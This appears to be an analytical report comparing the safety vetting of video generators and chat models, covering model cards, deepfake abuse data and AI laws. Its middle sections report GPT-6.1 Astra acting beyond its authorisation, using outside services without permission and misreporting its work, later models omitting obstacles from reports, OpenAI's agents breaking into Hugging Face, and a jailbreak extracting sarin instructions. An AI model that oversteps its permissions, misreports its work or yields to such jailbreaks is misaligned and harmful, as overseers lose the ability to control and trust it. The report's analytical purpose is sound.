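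In 2024 OpenAI had also given a reason for treating video less strictly than chat. It wrote that for Sora to serve storytellers, it would have to give artists more flexibility in some sensitive areas than a general-purpose tool like ChatGPT allows. OpenAI didn't name the areas, but a war film, for example, needs to show injuries that few ChatGPT users have reason to request. This argument is about who uses the tool and why, so it can be right even if video is more dangerous than chat. It was stronger for the first Sora, which OpenAI had developed with artists and limited to adults, than for an app with teenage users and a public feed.

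Google DeepMind withheld a single ability of Gemini Omni, editing speech in existing videos, while it worked out how to offer it safely. eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026) reports that users could still create avatars with their own face and voice after recording themselves speaking a series of numbers. The distinction makes sense because a video with edited speech keeps the real face and setting, and Groh and colleagues found that people trusted a voice more when it accompanied real footage.

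Some limits that look like safety measures have other purposes. Omni's clips last ten seconds, and eWeek reports that Google chose that length to make the tool easier to offer widely. So the number of restrictions on a model would be a poor measure of how dangerous its developer thinks it is.

### What OpenAI kept from users of its language models

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It did this because the model had a Critical rating. Everyone else got a version that refused advanced cyber requests, so the restriction depended on both the user and the request.

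OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but withheld it because of how the model itself behaved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

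Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping short. That improvement made this problem harder to fix, because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more useful but also more likely to use an outside service without permission. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the same underlying model for later versions and train it further by rewarding the right behaviour.

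A video generator without tools can produce the wrong clip, but it can't exceed its authority while making one. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 is therefore evidence that agents need an additional kind of vetting, but it provides little evidence about whether chat models need more vetting than video models.

On November 5, OpenAI announced a separate model for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set, and available through a programme called Daybreak. Twelve days later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

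In OpenAI's tests on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with stricter default limits. The company acknowledged that these would hinder some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks.

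PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* criticised the release because it offered all customers capabilities comparable to those OpenAI had reserved for vetted security teams two weeks earlier. This is accurate about the models but leaves out the restrictions on their use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's plan to offer a version with fewer cyber refusals only to a smaller group approved for "Daybreak Red". Ordinary customers therefore got a more capable model that refused more cyber requests. The criticism would still apply to anyone who could get past the refusals, and OpenAI had found in early tests that the new models resisted such attempts less well than GPT-6 Astra. It adjusted the refusals before release.

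It is also unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for a similar reason. The omissions may have been less serious this time, but outsiders would need scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests to know whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had accepted more risk.

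Formally stricter vetting doesn't guarantee stronger protection, as two releases in May 2025 show. Google released Veo 3 in the same week that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under "ASL-3" protections, which it reserves for models that pose substantial risk. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) explains that Opus 4 had given people a clear advantage in trials of how well it could help them acquire biological weapons. Google had found only limited weapons capability in Veo 3, so Anthropic had good reason to give Opus 4 extra protection. However, a researcher soon got Opus 4 to produce more than 15 pages of instructions for making sarin, a nerve gas. Anthropic had also weakened one of its ASL-3 security requirements shortly before the release.

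### Checking the output before anyone sees it

A developer can inspect a whole video before the user sees any of it. For the first Sora, OpenAI examined two frames per second of each finished clip for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. For Sora 2, it added a reasoning model, trained on its content policies, that could block a finished clip if the earlier checks had failed to.

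Chat text usually appears as the model writes it. A filter can stop a reply halfway, but the user has already read the beginning, which may be enough to cause harm. The developer could hold back each reply until a filter had checked all of it, but the user would have to wait. Developers can compensate by training the model to refuse harmful requests.

This advantage of video disappears when a model generates it live. Runway, which makes video models, described the problem in September 2026 as it prepared to release real-time models. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, explains that a streamed video reaches the user before the usual final check can take place. Runway therefore planned three checks:

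- A fast classifier examines the prompt and any uploads before the stream starts.
- Another model reviews frames during the stream, in less than half a second on average, and stops the stream if it finds a problem.
- A final check covers the whole video before the user can download or share it, to catch temporal risks that single frames don't reveal.

In Runway's tests, the check on the prompt blocked most of the worst material. Some borderline prompts got through, and the video briefly showed prohibited content, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. At 24 frames per second, a half-second delay lets through about 12 frames. Runway's average delay is shorter than that, but individual delays could be longer.

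How much a slow frame check matters depends on who could be harmed. Half a second of gore can upset the user watching it. If the clip shows someone else, the final check is more important because it prevents the user from exporting the video. But the user could still record the screen during the stream, so a slow frame check could leave them with a few usable seconds of a fake.

### Provenance marks and Public Citizen's criticism

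Provenance marks help people find out where a clip came from after it has left the service. OpenAI used several for Sora 2:

- Metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard, recorded the clip's origin in the file.
- A visible, moving watermark told viewers that Sora had made the clip.
- Internal search tools let OpenAI's staff match a picture or sound to a Sora video.

Google adds SynthID, an invisible watermark, to Omni's videos, and people can check for it in the Gemini app, Google Search and Chrome. But a viewer who doesn't suspect a clip is unlikely to check. Metadata also helps only if it is still in the file and somebody looks at it. A visible watermark takes the least effort from viewers, but OpenAI gradually relied on it less. It said at launch that all Sora 2 outputs carried one, and then wrote in March 2026 that "many" did.

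Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argued in 2025 that these protections were inadequate. In a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, it urged the company to pause Sora 2 and agree on firm limits with legal experts, civil rights organisations and democracy advocates, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Warns of Increased AI Propaganda, Deepfakes, and Harassment* (2025). The group feared election propaganda and sexual deepfakes. It said researchers had bypassed the impersonation safeguards within 24 hours of launch, and that free online tools could remove the watermark in under four minutes.

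OpenAI didn't pause the app. It had already acknowledged in its system card that some violations might get past the safeguards, and had described the limited launch as a way to learn and adjust. In March 2026 OpenAI defended its approach in general terms, without mentioning Public Citizen. It listed its checks on prompts, frames and speech, and said its internal tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy".

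Public Citizen was right about the visible watermark, which is unreliable if anyone can remove it in minutes. OpenAI's search tools would still work on a clip with the watermark removed, but only its own staff could use them, so they would help investigators more than viewers. The 24-hour bypass is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how often ordinary users got past the safeguards. Public Citizen also demanded "guarantees" against profound social risks before any public release. No developer could offer those for a chat model either, so the demand can't justify treating video differently.

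### Should developers vet video more strictly?

None of these companies has set out a full argument for vetting video models more strictly than chat models, but one can be assembled from their reasons and their critics':

- A video can injure an identifiable person who never used the model.
- Nobody can recall a clip once a user has exported it.
- Viewers often can't tell that a model made it.

Harm to identifiable people is well documented and is the best reason for the opt-in rule. But most subjects of video, such as invented landscapes or cartoons, don't harm anyone in this way. Chat can also harm people who never used it. Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of the man who killed her, and OpenAI's agents tested Hugging Face's defences though Hugging Face hadn't asked them to. The risk to identifiable people therefore justifies strict control of likenesses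 in any kind of output, including the still images that Grok posted, but not stricter vetting of every video.

Exported clips can't be recalled, and neither can copied text or stolen data. Before export, a video service still has some control. Sora let people delete videos featuring their character, including other users' drafts, and Runway plans its last check for the moment before download. Irreversibility is a good reason to make export the strictest point in the process, as long as a clip that stays in the app can do little damage there. That condition wouldn't hold for a public feed, where strangers may watch a clip thousands of times before anyone deletes it.

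Xue and colleagues found that viewers often mistake AI clips for real ones. Readers can't easily tell who wrote a paragraph either, but footage serves as evidence that something happened, while most people know that anyone can write a false sentence. This is a good reason for strict rules on realistic fake events. It doesn't apply to sexual deepfakes, the best-documented harm from video. A viewer who knows that a picture is fake can still use it to humiliate the person in it, so better labels would do little to help that person.

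Together, the premises support narrow rules for real people, realistic news events and export. They don't show that a video model generally needs more testing than a chat model, because they leave out what the chat model can do.

### Would abusers simply use another model?

Even if all three premises were true, stricter vetting would achieve little if abusers could switch to an unfiltered model. Suppose that a share a of the requests for some feature are harmful, that each of these does damage H, and that refusing a harmless request costs C. If a fraction s of abusers would give up rather than go elsewhere, then blocking the feature is worthwhile when:

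s · a · H > (1 − a) · C

If a harmful clip does 100 times as much damage as a needless refusal, and every abuser would give up when blocked, blocking is worthwhile once about 1% of requests are harmful. If half of the abusers would switch to another tool instead, the threshold rises to about 2%. Switching weakens the case for a restriction, but eliminates it only if nearly all abusers switch.

*Video Deepfake Abuse*, by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, provides evidence on switching by studying models with openly released weights. Checks like those of OpenAI and Runway don't work on these models, because users can remove them. In October 2025 the researchers identified ten popular families of open-weight video models. They counted search results for each family in general and sexual communities on Reddit, on Civitai, a site where users share modified models, and in an archive of Civitai's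 contents.

| Model family | Reddit, general | Reddit, sexual | Civitai models, general | Civitai models, sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 15.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Six other families | 40.7% | 7.9% | 23.8% | 8.5% |

Four model families accounted for more than 90% of the sexual results on both Reddit and Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use all four disproportionately for sexual content, but the evidence is much stronger for Wan than for the others. Only Wan had a larger share of the sexual results than of the general results on both sites and in a separate count of videos. The counts cover all sexual content, which the researchers treat as a proxy for material made without consent.

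The developers had published little about how they tried to prevent this. None of the ten reported a staged release or tests of whether users could retrain the model to make sexual content. Alibaba's technical report had one sentence on filtering such material out of Wan's training data. When the researchers wrote to all ten developers, only CogVideoX's replied, briefly.

The best evidence that release choices matter comes from Stable Diffusion, an earlier image model. Stability AI released the first version in August 2022 with open weights and a filter that users could switch off. It had trained the model on web data that included pornography and child abuse material. That November it released version 2.0, after filtering adult content out of the training data. Searches on Civitai for three sexual terms later found at least 179,345 results for the 1.x versions and 128 for 2.x. They also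 found at least 300,000 for SDXL, the company's next major model, which it released in July 2023, apparently without such filtering.

Filtering can't account for the whole drop. Kamachee and colleagues also counted the models that users had adapted from each generation, and found 37,075 sexual ones based on 1.x and 186 based on 2.x, about 200 times fewer. From the ratios they report, the number of ordinary adapted models fell from about 76,000 to about 930, or roughly 80 times. Version 2.x was therefore unpopular overall, though sexual uses fell further. Filtering may have caused some of this wider unpopularity, since one Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned 2.x because it couldn't make sexual content.

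That episode also shows that one developer's caution is much less effective when others offer what it has removed. Many users stayed with the older model, which they could still download, or moved to SDXL. Likewise, when Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that making abuse harder still reduces it, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this with online piracy, where one analysis found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is indirect, but it supports the same conclusion as the formula, that a restriction can be useful even if it doesn't stop the most determined people.

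Closed weights don't guarantee safety either. In the November 2025 data, Grok's video generator accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions on Reddit, although its share of general discussions was larger. Sexualised Grok images surged a few weeks later, peaking at 7,751 in an hour. But xAI could restrict Grok after the surge began, whereas Alibaba can't withdraw the copies of Wan that people have already downloaded. Releasing weights therefore needs stricter vetting than launching a filtered service, whether the model makes video or text.

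### Should developers vet chat models more strictly?

The case for stricter vetting of chat models depends on the worst that could happen:

- A language model could contribute to far greater harm than a video model could.
- Nobody could undo that harm afterwards.
- Restrictions before release can prevent it.

The difference in worst-case harm is real for the most capable language models, especially those with tools, but not for every chat model. GPT-4o, for example, was rated low risk for weapons and cyberattacks. Developers should therefore base extra vetting on what they find a model can do, as OpenAI did with Astra. A video model that could teach laboratory work accurately should get the same extra vetting.

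Preventing harm is more valuable when the harm is permanent. If helping with a weapon does a million times as much damage as a needless refusal, a restriction is worthwhile even when only about one request in a million is harmful. But nobody knows the real figures, and someone could justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. Some refusals also do more harm than others. A security team that can't get help with a flaw may leave its own systems open to the kind of attack the refusal was meant to prevent. Vetting users, as OpenAI does through Daybreak, is sensible because it lets defenders use the model without giving everyone the same access.

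Restrictions at release can come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so limits on customers would not have stopped them. Models that can act therefore need controls during training and testing too. Video models without tools don't need these controls, so this is the clearest case for vetting language models more strictly.

Vetting for the worst case also does not protect most of the people whom chat harms. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still encourage a delusion. OpenAI tests for this separately, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses. Users in crisis need those tests to be as demanding as the ones for cyberattack, but OpenAI's framework has no rule for withholding a model based on their results.

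## How are these judgements recorded, and what does the law require?

Developers publish long, detailed records for their most capable language models and short ones for video models. None of the cards compared here ranks one kind of model against the other, and none of the laws described below requires such a ranking. Laws on powerful models apply mainly based on how much computing power was used to train a model, so they affect the largest language models first. Laws on deepfakes and intimate imagery apply to what a model produces, so they mostly affect images and video.

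### The cards side by side

The word counts in this table are approximate.

| Card | Length | Numerical safety results | Outside testers | Severe-risk findings | Who approved release | Comparison with another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 40,000 words | Dozens of tests | UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan | Critical for cyberattack, High for biology and chemistry, below High for AI self-improvement | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | GPT-5.6 Sol, throughout |
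| Sora 2 (September 2025) | 2,100 words | 12 percentages | OpenAI's Red Team Network | None given | Not named | The first Sora, without numbers |
| Veo 3 (May 2025) | 1,100 words | None | Specialist teams, not named | Little evidence of risk, or limited capability | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Dedicated deepfake tools, without numbers |
| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | 800 words | None | None mentioned | None given | Not named | Other Gemini models, on safety approach only |

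Some of the difference in length is reasonable, because much of the Astra card concerns cyberattacks and unauthorised actions, which a video generator without tools can't carry out. But the Astra card also lets readers check OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology because it passed the threshold on three of four tests. On the fourth, which involves correcting faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 45.37% even with refusals counted as correct, below the threshold of 54%. OpenAI added that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. A reader could argue from this that the rating is too cautious. Readers can't challenge Google's finding of "limited" weapons capability in Veo 3 in this way, because Google published no scores or thresholds with it.

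Named outside testers can also report results that differ from the developer's own. OpenAI's experts found that Astra could break into a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI published both findings. For Sora 2, OpenAI described what its outside testers tried and how it used their findings, but didn't publish the findings. The red teamers for Omni Flash worked outside the development team but may still have worked at Google.

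Kamachee and colleagues report that Alibaba published less about safety for its Wan video models, whose technical report has one sentence on filtering out sexual content.

Cards also change after release. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, shows updates to the Veo 3 card in January 2026 and the Omni Flash card in August, but gives only the date of each card's latest version. The table describes the original versions, which are better evidence of what Google told the public at release. OpenAI's Astra card has a log of changes, including a correction to health scores that a faulty test setup had distorted. OpenAI also issues separate addenda to older cards, and several appear in its list of safety publications, *Deployment safety*. A log or an addendum lets readers see what the developer had published when it made its decision.

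### What the cards compare a model with

Developers most often compare a model with its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported areas where Astra did slightly worse. For example, its score for answering harmless biology questions was 0.978, down from 0.989, on a scale where 1 means no needless refusals.

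Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) has a much less detailed comparison. Its only safety result is a sentence stating that Google DeepMind saw no "safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1. The quality results are more precise, though they compare Lite with a different model, Veo 3.1 Fast. Lite won 54.6% of comparisons on 1,000 written prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts that included a picture. Given those sample sizes, a reader can calculate that the first result is a real lead and the second is consistent with a tie. The safety claim can't be checked this way because Google DeepMind gave neither a score nor a number of prompts.

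"No regression" can also hide a gradual decline in safety. Suppose that 2% of harmful requests succeed with the first model, and the developer's test can't detect a rise of less than half a percentage point. Each of the next five versions could be slightly worse than the last and still pass, taking the rate to almost 4.5%. Comparing every version with the first model as well as the previous one would reveal the trend.

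A developer can instead compare a new model with one it has already judged acceptable. Anthropic did this in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, where it argued that the new model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated as very low in alignment risk, and that the new model showed no new worrying tendencies. This argument works for two language models that can take the same tests, but it would be hard to make for a video model and a chat model because nobody has defined what "no more capable overall" would mean when comparing them.

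The cards' comparisons across modalities are mostly about safeguards. OpenAI wrote that Sora 2 used protections developed for GPT-4o's image generator and DALL·E. Google DeepMind wrote that its approach to Omni Flash was similar to its approach to other Gemini models. Two models can share safeguards without being equally dangerous, and the safeguards may work better on one than on the other.

Google's comparison of Veo 3 with existing deepfake tools concerns the hazard, but readers can't check it because Google didn't name the tools, describe the clips or say who judged them. In the same model card, Google named the rival models in its quality tests and gave the number of prompts in each set, so it could have documented the deepfake comparison in the same way.

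### How a new ability can go unassessed

Referring to an older model card avoids repetition and often does no harm. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers to the 3.7 card for more on the model's limitations. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to the 3.6 card for details of training data and hardware, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers to the 3.5 card for the same details. *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for limitations, and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. A reader may therefore have to open six documents. But the 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 cards each contain new safety results, so Google DeepMind did test those models.

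A card that relies on old safety results can miss the dangers of a model's new abilities. If the older card covers only written prompts and the new model also accepts a person's photograph, the old results don't apply to photographs. Testing photographs alone may not be enough either, because a harmless photograph and a harmless prompt can together produce a harmful clip.

Sora 2's card has a partial gap of this kind. For full details of its safeguards against child sexual abuse material, OpenAI referred readers to the card for the first Sora, which made silent clips. Sora 2 added speech and let users put their own likeness into videos. OpenAI described some protections for these features, including checks on audio transcripts and stricter limits when an upload seemed to show a child. However, Sora 2's results cover only adult sexual content, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and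 extremism, so the only published scores for child safety come from the older system.

Omni Flash has a larger gap, since its May card gives no severe-risk findings of its own. In the card, Google DeepMind links to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) when describing a similar safety approach, but doesn't claim that the older findings apply to Omni. Readers can't tell whether the company considered a new assessment unnecessary or carried one out and didn't publish it.

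Other Google model cards also rely on cards written for a different kind of model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* refers to a chat model's card for distribution, among other matters, and distribution depends little on the kind of output. Google DeepMind (2026) relies on the Gemini 3 Pro card for the limitations of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model for spoken conversation. Limitations are more likely to differ between modalities, since a chat model's card wouldn't normally cover whether a voice model mishears a caller or sounds like a real person.

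Even the basic description of a model can vary between documents. The May card lists video with sound as Omni Flash's only output, while Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, a page for developers, also lists text. The two may describe different versions of the service, but if Omni can answer in text, its developer should test it for the hazards of both a chat model and a video generator.

Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced that the newest version makes clips of up to 15 seconds. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, also reports more natural speech and editing over several turns of conversation. Longer clips leave more room for harm that develops over time, more natural speech makes impersonation more convincing, and editing in steps can produce a result that a user couldn't request directly. Google DeepMind published a separate card for this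 version. A good card would list each change and either give a new test result or explain why the old one still applies.

### Who decides

Unlike the Sora 2 and Omni Flash cards, the Veo 3 card names the body that made the release decision, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. Google says the development team ran tests to improve the model, and internal and external red teams looked for weaknesses. A group outside the development team then ran "assurance evaluations" for independent review. The council considered the risk assessments and test results before making its decision, and also helped shape the safety strategy.

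The card contains almost nothing about the council's reasoning. It doesn't name the council's members or give the standard they applied, any conditions they set or any disagreement among them. It also doesn't explain how they weighed the deepfake risk against the benefits for film-makers and teachers. The separate assurance group is a safeguard against a team assessing its own work, but both the group and the council are part of the company that wants to release the model.

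For Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended release, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The group relied on an internal safeguards report. OpenAI published a summary of the report and said it withheld some details because they could help attackers. Anthropic goes further in one respect by including a section on the release decision process in its card for Claude Opus 4.6.

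OpenAI's reason for secrecy is convincing for cyberattacks, where describing a weak point could help someone exploit it, but it is weaker for video. An abuser could use a filter's exact settings, but would learn little from a statement that the council accepted some risk of deepfakes because better tools already existed. Google could publish that kind of reasoning with little danger.

### When the EU treats a video model as general-purpose AI

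The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under a rough test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. A large text-to-video model can qualify even though it can't hold a conversation. A chess model trained with as much computation would not qualify, because its abilities are too narrow.

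For a transformer, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens or patches the model processes in training. A video model with 30 billion weights, trained on 5 trillion patches, would need about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. These numbers are invented, but such a model would be well above the threshold.

The developer of a general-purpose model must then:

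- keep technical documentation, including the model's inputs and outputs, training method, data and compute, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request;
- give other companies the information they need to build the model into their products;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Most of this record isn't public, so readers may not see any of it, even when the law requires a fuller account than a model card.

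Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11 times the compute of the imagined video model. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria include modality, and the Act refers to the state of the art for each modality, so the Commission could designate a leading video model without showing that its compute rivals that of the largest language models.

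A video model built on a language model could also cross the threshold because the compute used to train the language model counts towards the total. Omni may be built this way, but its May card doesn't include its training compute or whether it began as a Gemini model. The Veo 3 card lists the type of chip Google used but not the amount of compute. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the cards which duties apply.

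The EU's voluntary code of practice is one way for developers to meet the stricter duties. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model subject to those duties, explaining why they consider its risk acceptable. They must always consider four risks: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code's definition of manipulation includes deceiving large populations, so it could cover fabricated video better than Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires interaction with the model.

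### Rules on what a model produces

The AI Act's rules on output apply regardless of computing power. Providers of generators must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The Act's disclosure rules are stricter for video than for text. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, defined as an image, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic, must disclose it, with lighter requirements for evidently artistic or satirical work. AI-generated text must be disclosed only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not if someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

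The duty to disclose a deepfake doesn't apply to people acting privately, so much of the worst abuse falls outside it. A student who makes a sexual video of a classmate, for example, may have no duty to label it.

The EU's ban on AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material has applied since December 2, 2026. A small model can cause this harm as easily as a large one, so a compute threshold would make little sense. The ban is one of the AI Act's prohibited practices, for which the maximum fine is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The maximum is 3% for breaching the duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk. This difference doesn't mean that legislators considered sexual deepfakes more dangerous than cyberattacks, because a company is more likely to make an honest mistake when assessing an uncertain risk than when following a clear ban.

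American federal law addresses publication through the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from real images. Online platforms where users share content must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This removal rule could cover an app with a public feed, such as Sora's, but it doesn't cover a generator that only returns a clip to its user. The Act doesn't require developers to test a model before release, and it doesn't cover written sexual stories about real people.

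California's AI Transparency Act, which exempts text, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether content came from their system.

### American laws on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to "foundation models" whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines foundation models as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The definition doesn't exclude video, but training the imagined video model above would take only about 1/110 of the threshold. As in the EU, earlier training counts toward the total, so a video model built on a very large language model is the most likely to qualify.

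A developer covered by the Act must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and may include it in a system card. The report must list the kinds of output the model supports. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A deepfake generator would rarely meet this definition, even if it harmed thousands of people in separate incidents. So a video model could be large enough for the law to apply without its developer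 having to assess its best-documented harms.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it uses the same compute threshold and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. As with these laws, whether Illinois's law on frontier developers applies to a video model depends on whether the model is large enough and whether the law covers the kind of harm it causes.

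China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, treat text and video more alike than California's do. They require visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content, including text. A video needs a visible label at the start and near the player. Platforms must also check for the metadata and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic.

| Rule | What triggers it | Video model | Chat model |
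|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose duties | About 10²³ FLOP and a broad range of tasks | Yes, if large | Yes, if large |
| EU systemic-risk duties | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Possible | Largest models |
| EU deepfake disclosure | Realistic fake image, audio or video | Yes | Only some published text |
| EU ban on intimate imagery | Kind of output | Yes | Only if it makes images or video |
| Take It Down Act | Publication without consent | Covers publishers and platforms, not models | Not for text |
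| California AI Transparency Act | One million monthly users | Yes | Not for text |
| California and New York frontier laws | 10²⁶ operations | Unlikely, but possible | Largest models |
| China's labelling rules | AI-generated content | Yes | Yes |

### A record for comparing video with chat

A developer could write its own short record to justify vetting one kind of output more strictly than another. In this example, an invented company is deciding whether its video model or its chat model should get the next round of safety work.

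| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Versions compared | Video model 2.1 and chat model 5.0, both as consumer products and without tools |
| Harm categories | Sexual clips of real people and fraud for video; worsened crises and fraud for chat |
| Evidence | Tests on harmful requests, user reports and a sample of conversations, with dates and sample sizes |
| Severity weights | Sexual clip 100, worsened crisis 100, fraudulent clip 10, fraudulent text 2 |
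| Uncertainty | Worsened crises could number from 100 to 1,600 a year |
| Safeguards assumed | Filters on, likeness by consent only, no release of weights |
| Provisional decision | Video first |
| What would reverse it | More than 500 worsened crises a year, or a change in the weights |

The company estimates that each year, despite the safeguards, its video model produces 500 sexual clips of real people and 2,000 fraudulent clips. With the weights above, video scores 500 × 100 + 2,000 × 10 = 70,000. The company estimates that chat worsens 400 crises and produces 10,000 fraudulent texts, so chat scores 400 × 100 + 10,000 × 2 = 60,000.

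Video scores only slightly higher than chat. Chat would score higher if the true number of worsened crises were above 500, or if the company gave a sexual clip a weight of 50 instead of 100, which would lower video's score to 45,000. The weights are moral judgements that no test can settle, so the company should explain who chose them and why.

Safeguards need their own entry because the same model can pose different risks in different products. Anthropic released one model in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 had a different level of protection. A judgement about one form wouldn't automatically apply to the other. In the invented case, releasing the video model's weights would invalidate the record because users could remove the filters.

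The company should assess catastrophic risks separately, because a guessed probability multiplied by an enormous severity could outweigh everything else in the table. If either model came close to a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, the company would apply its safety framework regardless of the scores.

The company can also use the record to decide what to measure next. The range for worsened crises extends well above and below 500, so the company could review a larger sample of conversations before committing its budget to video.
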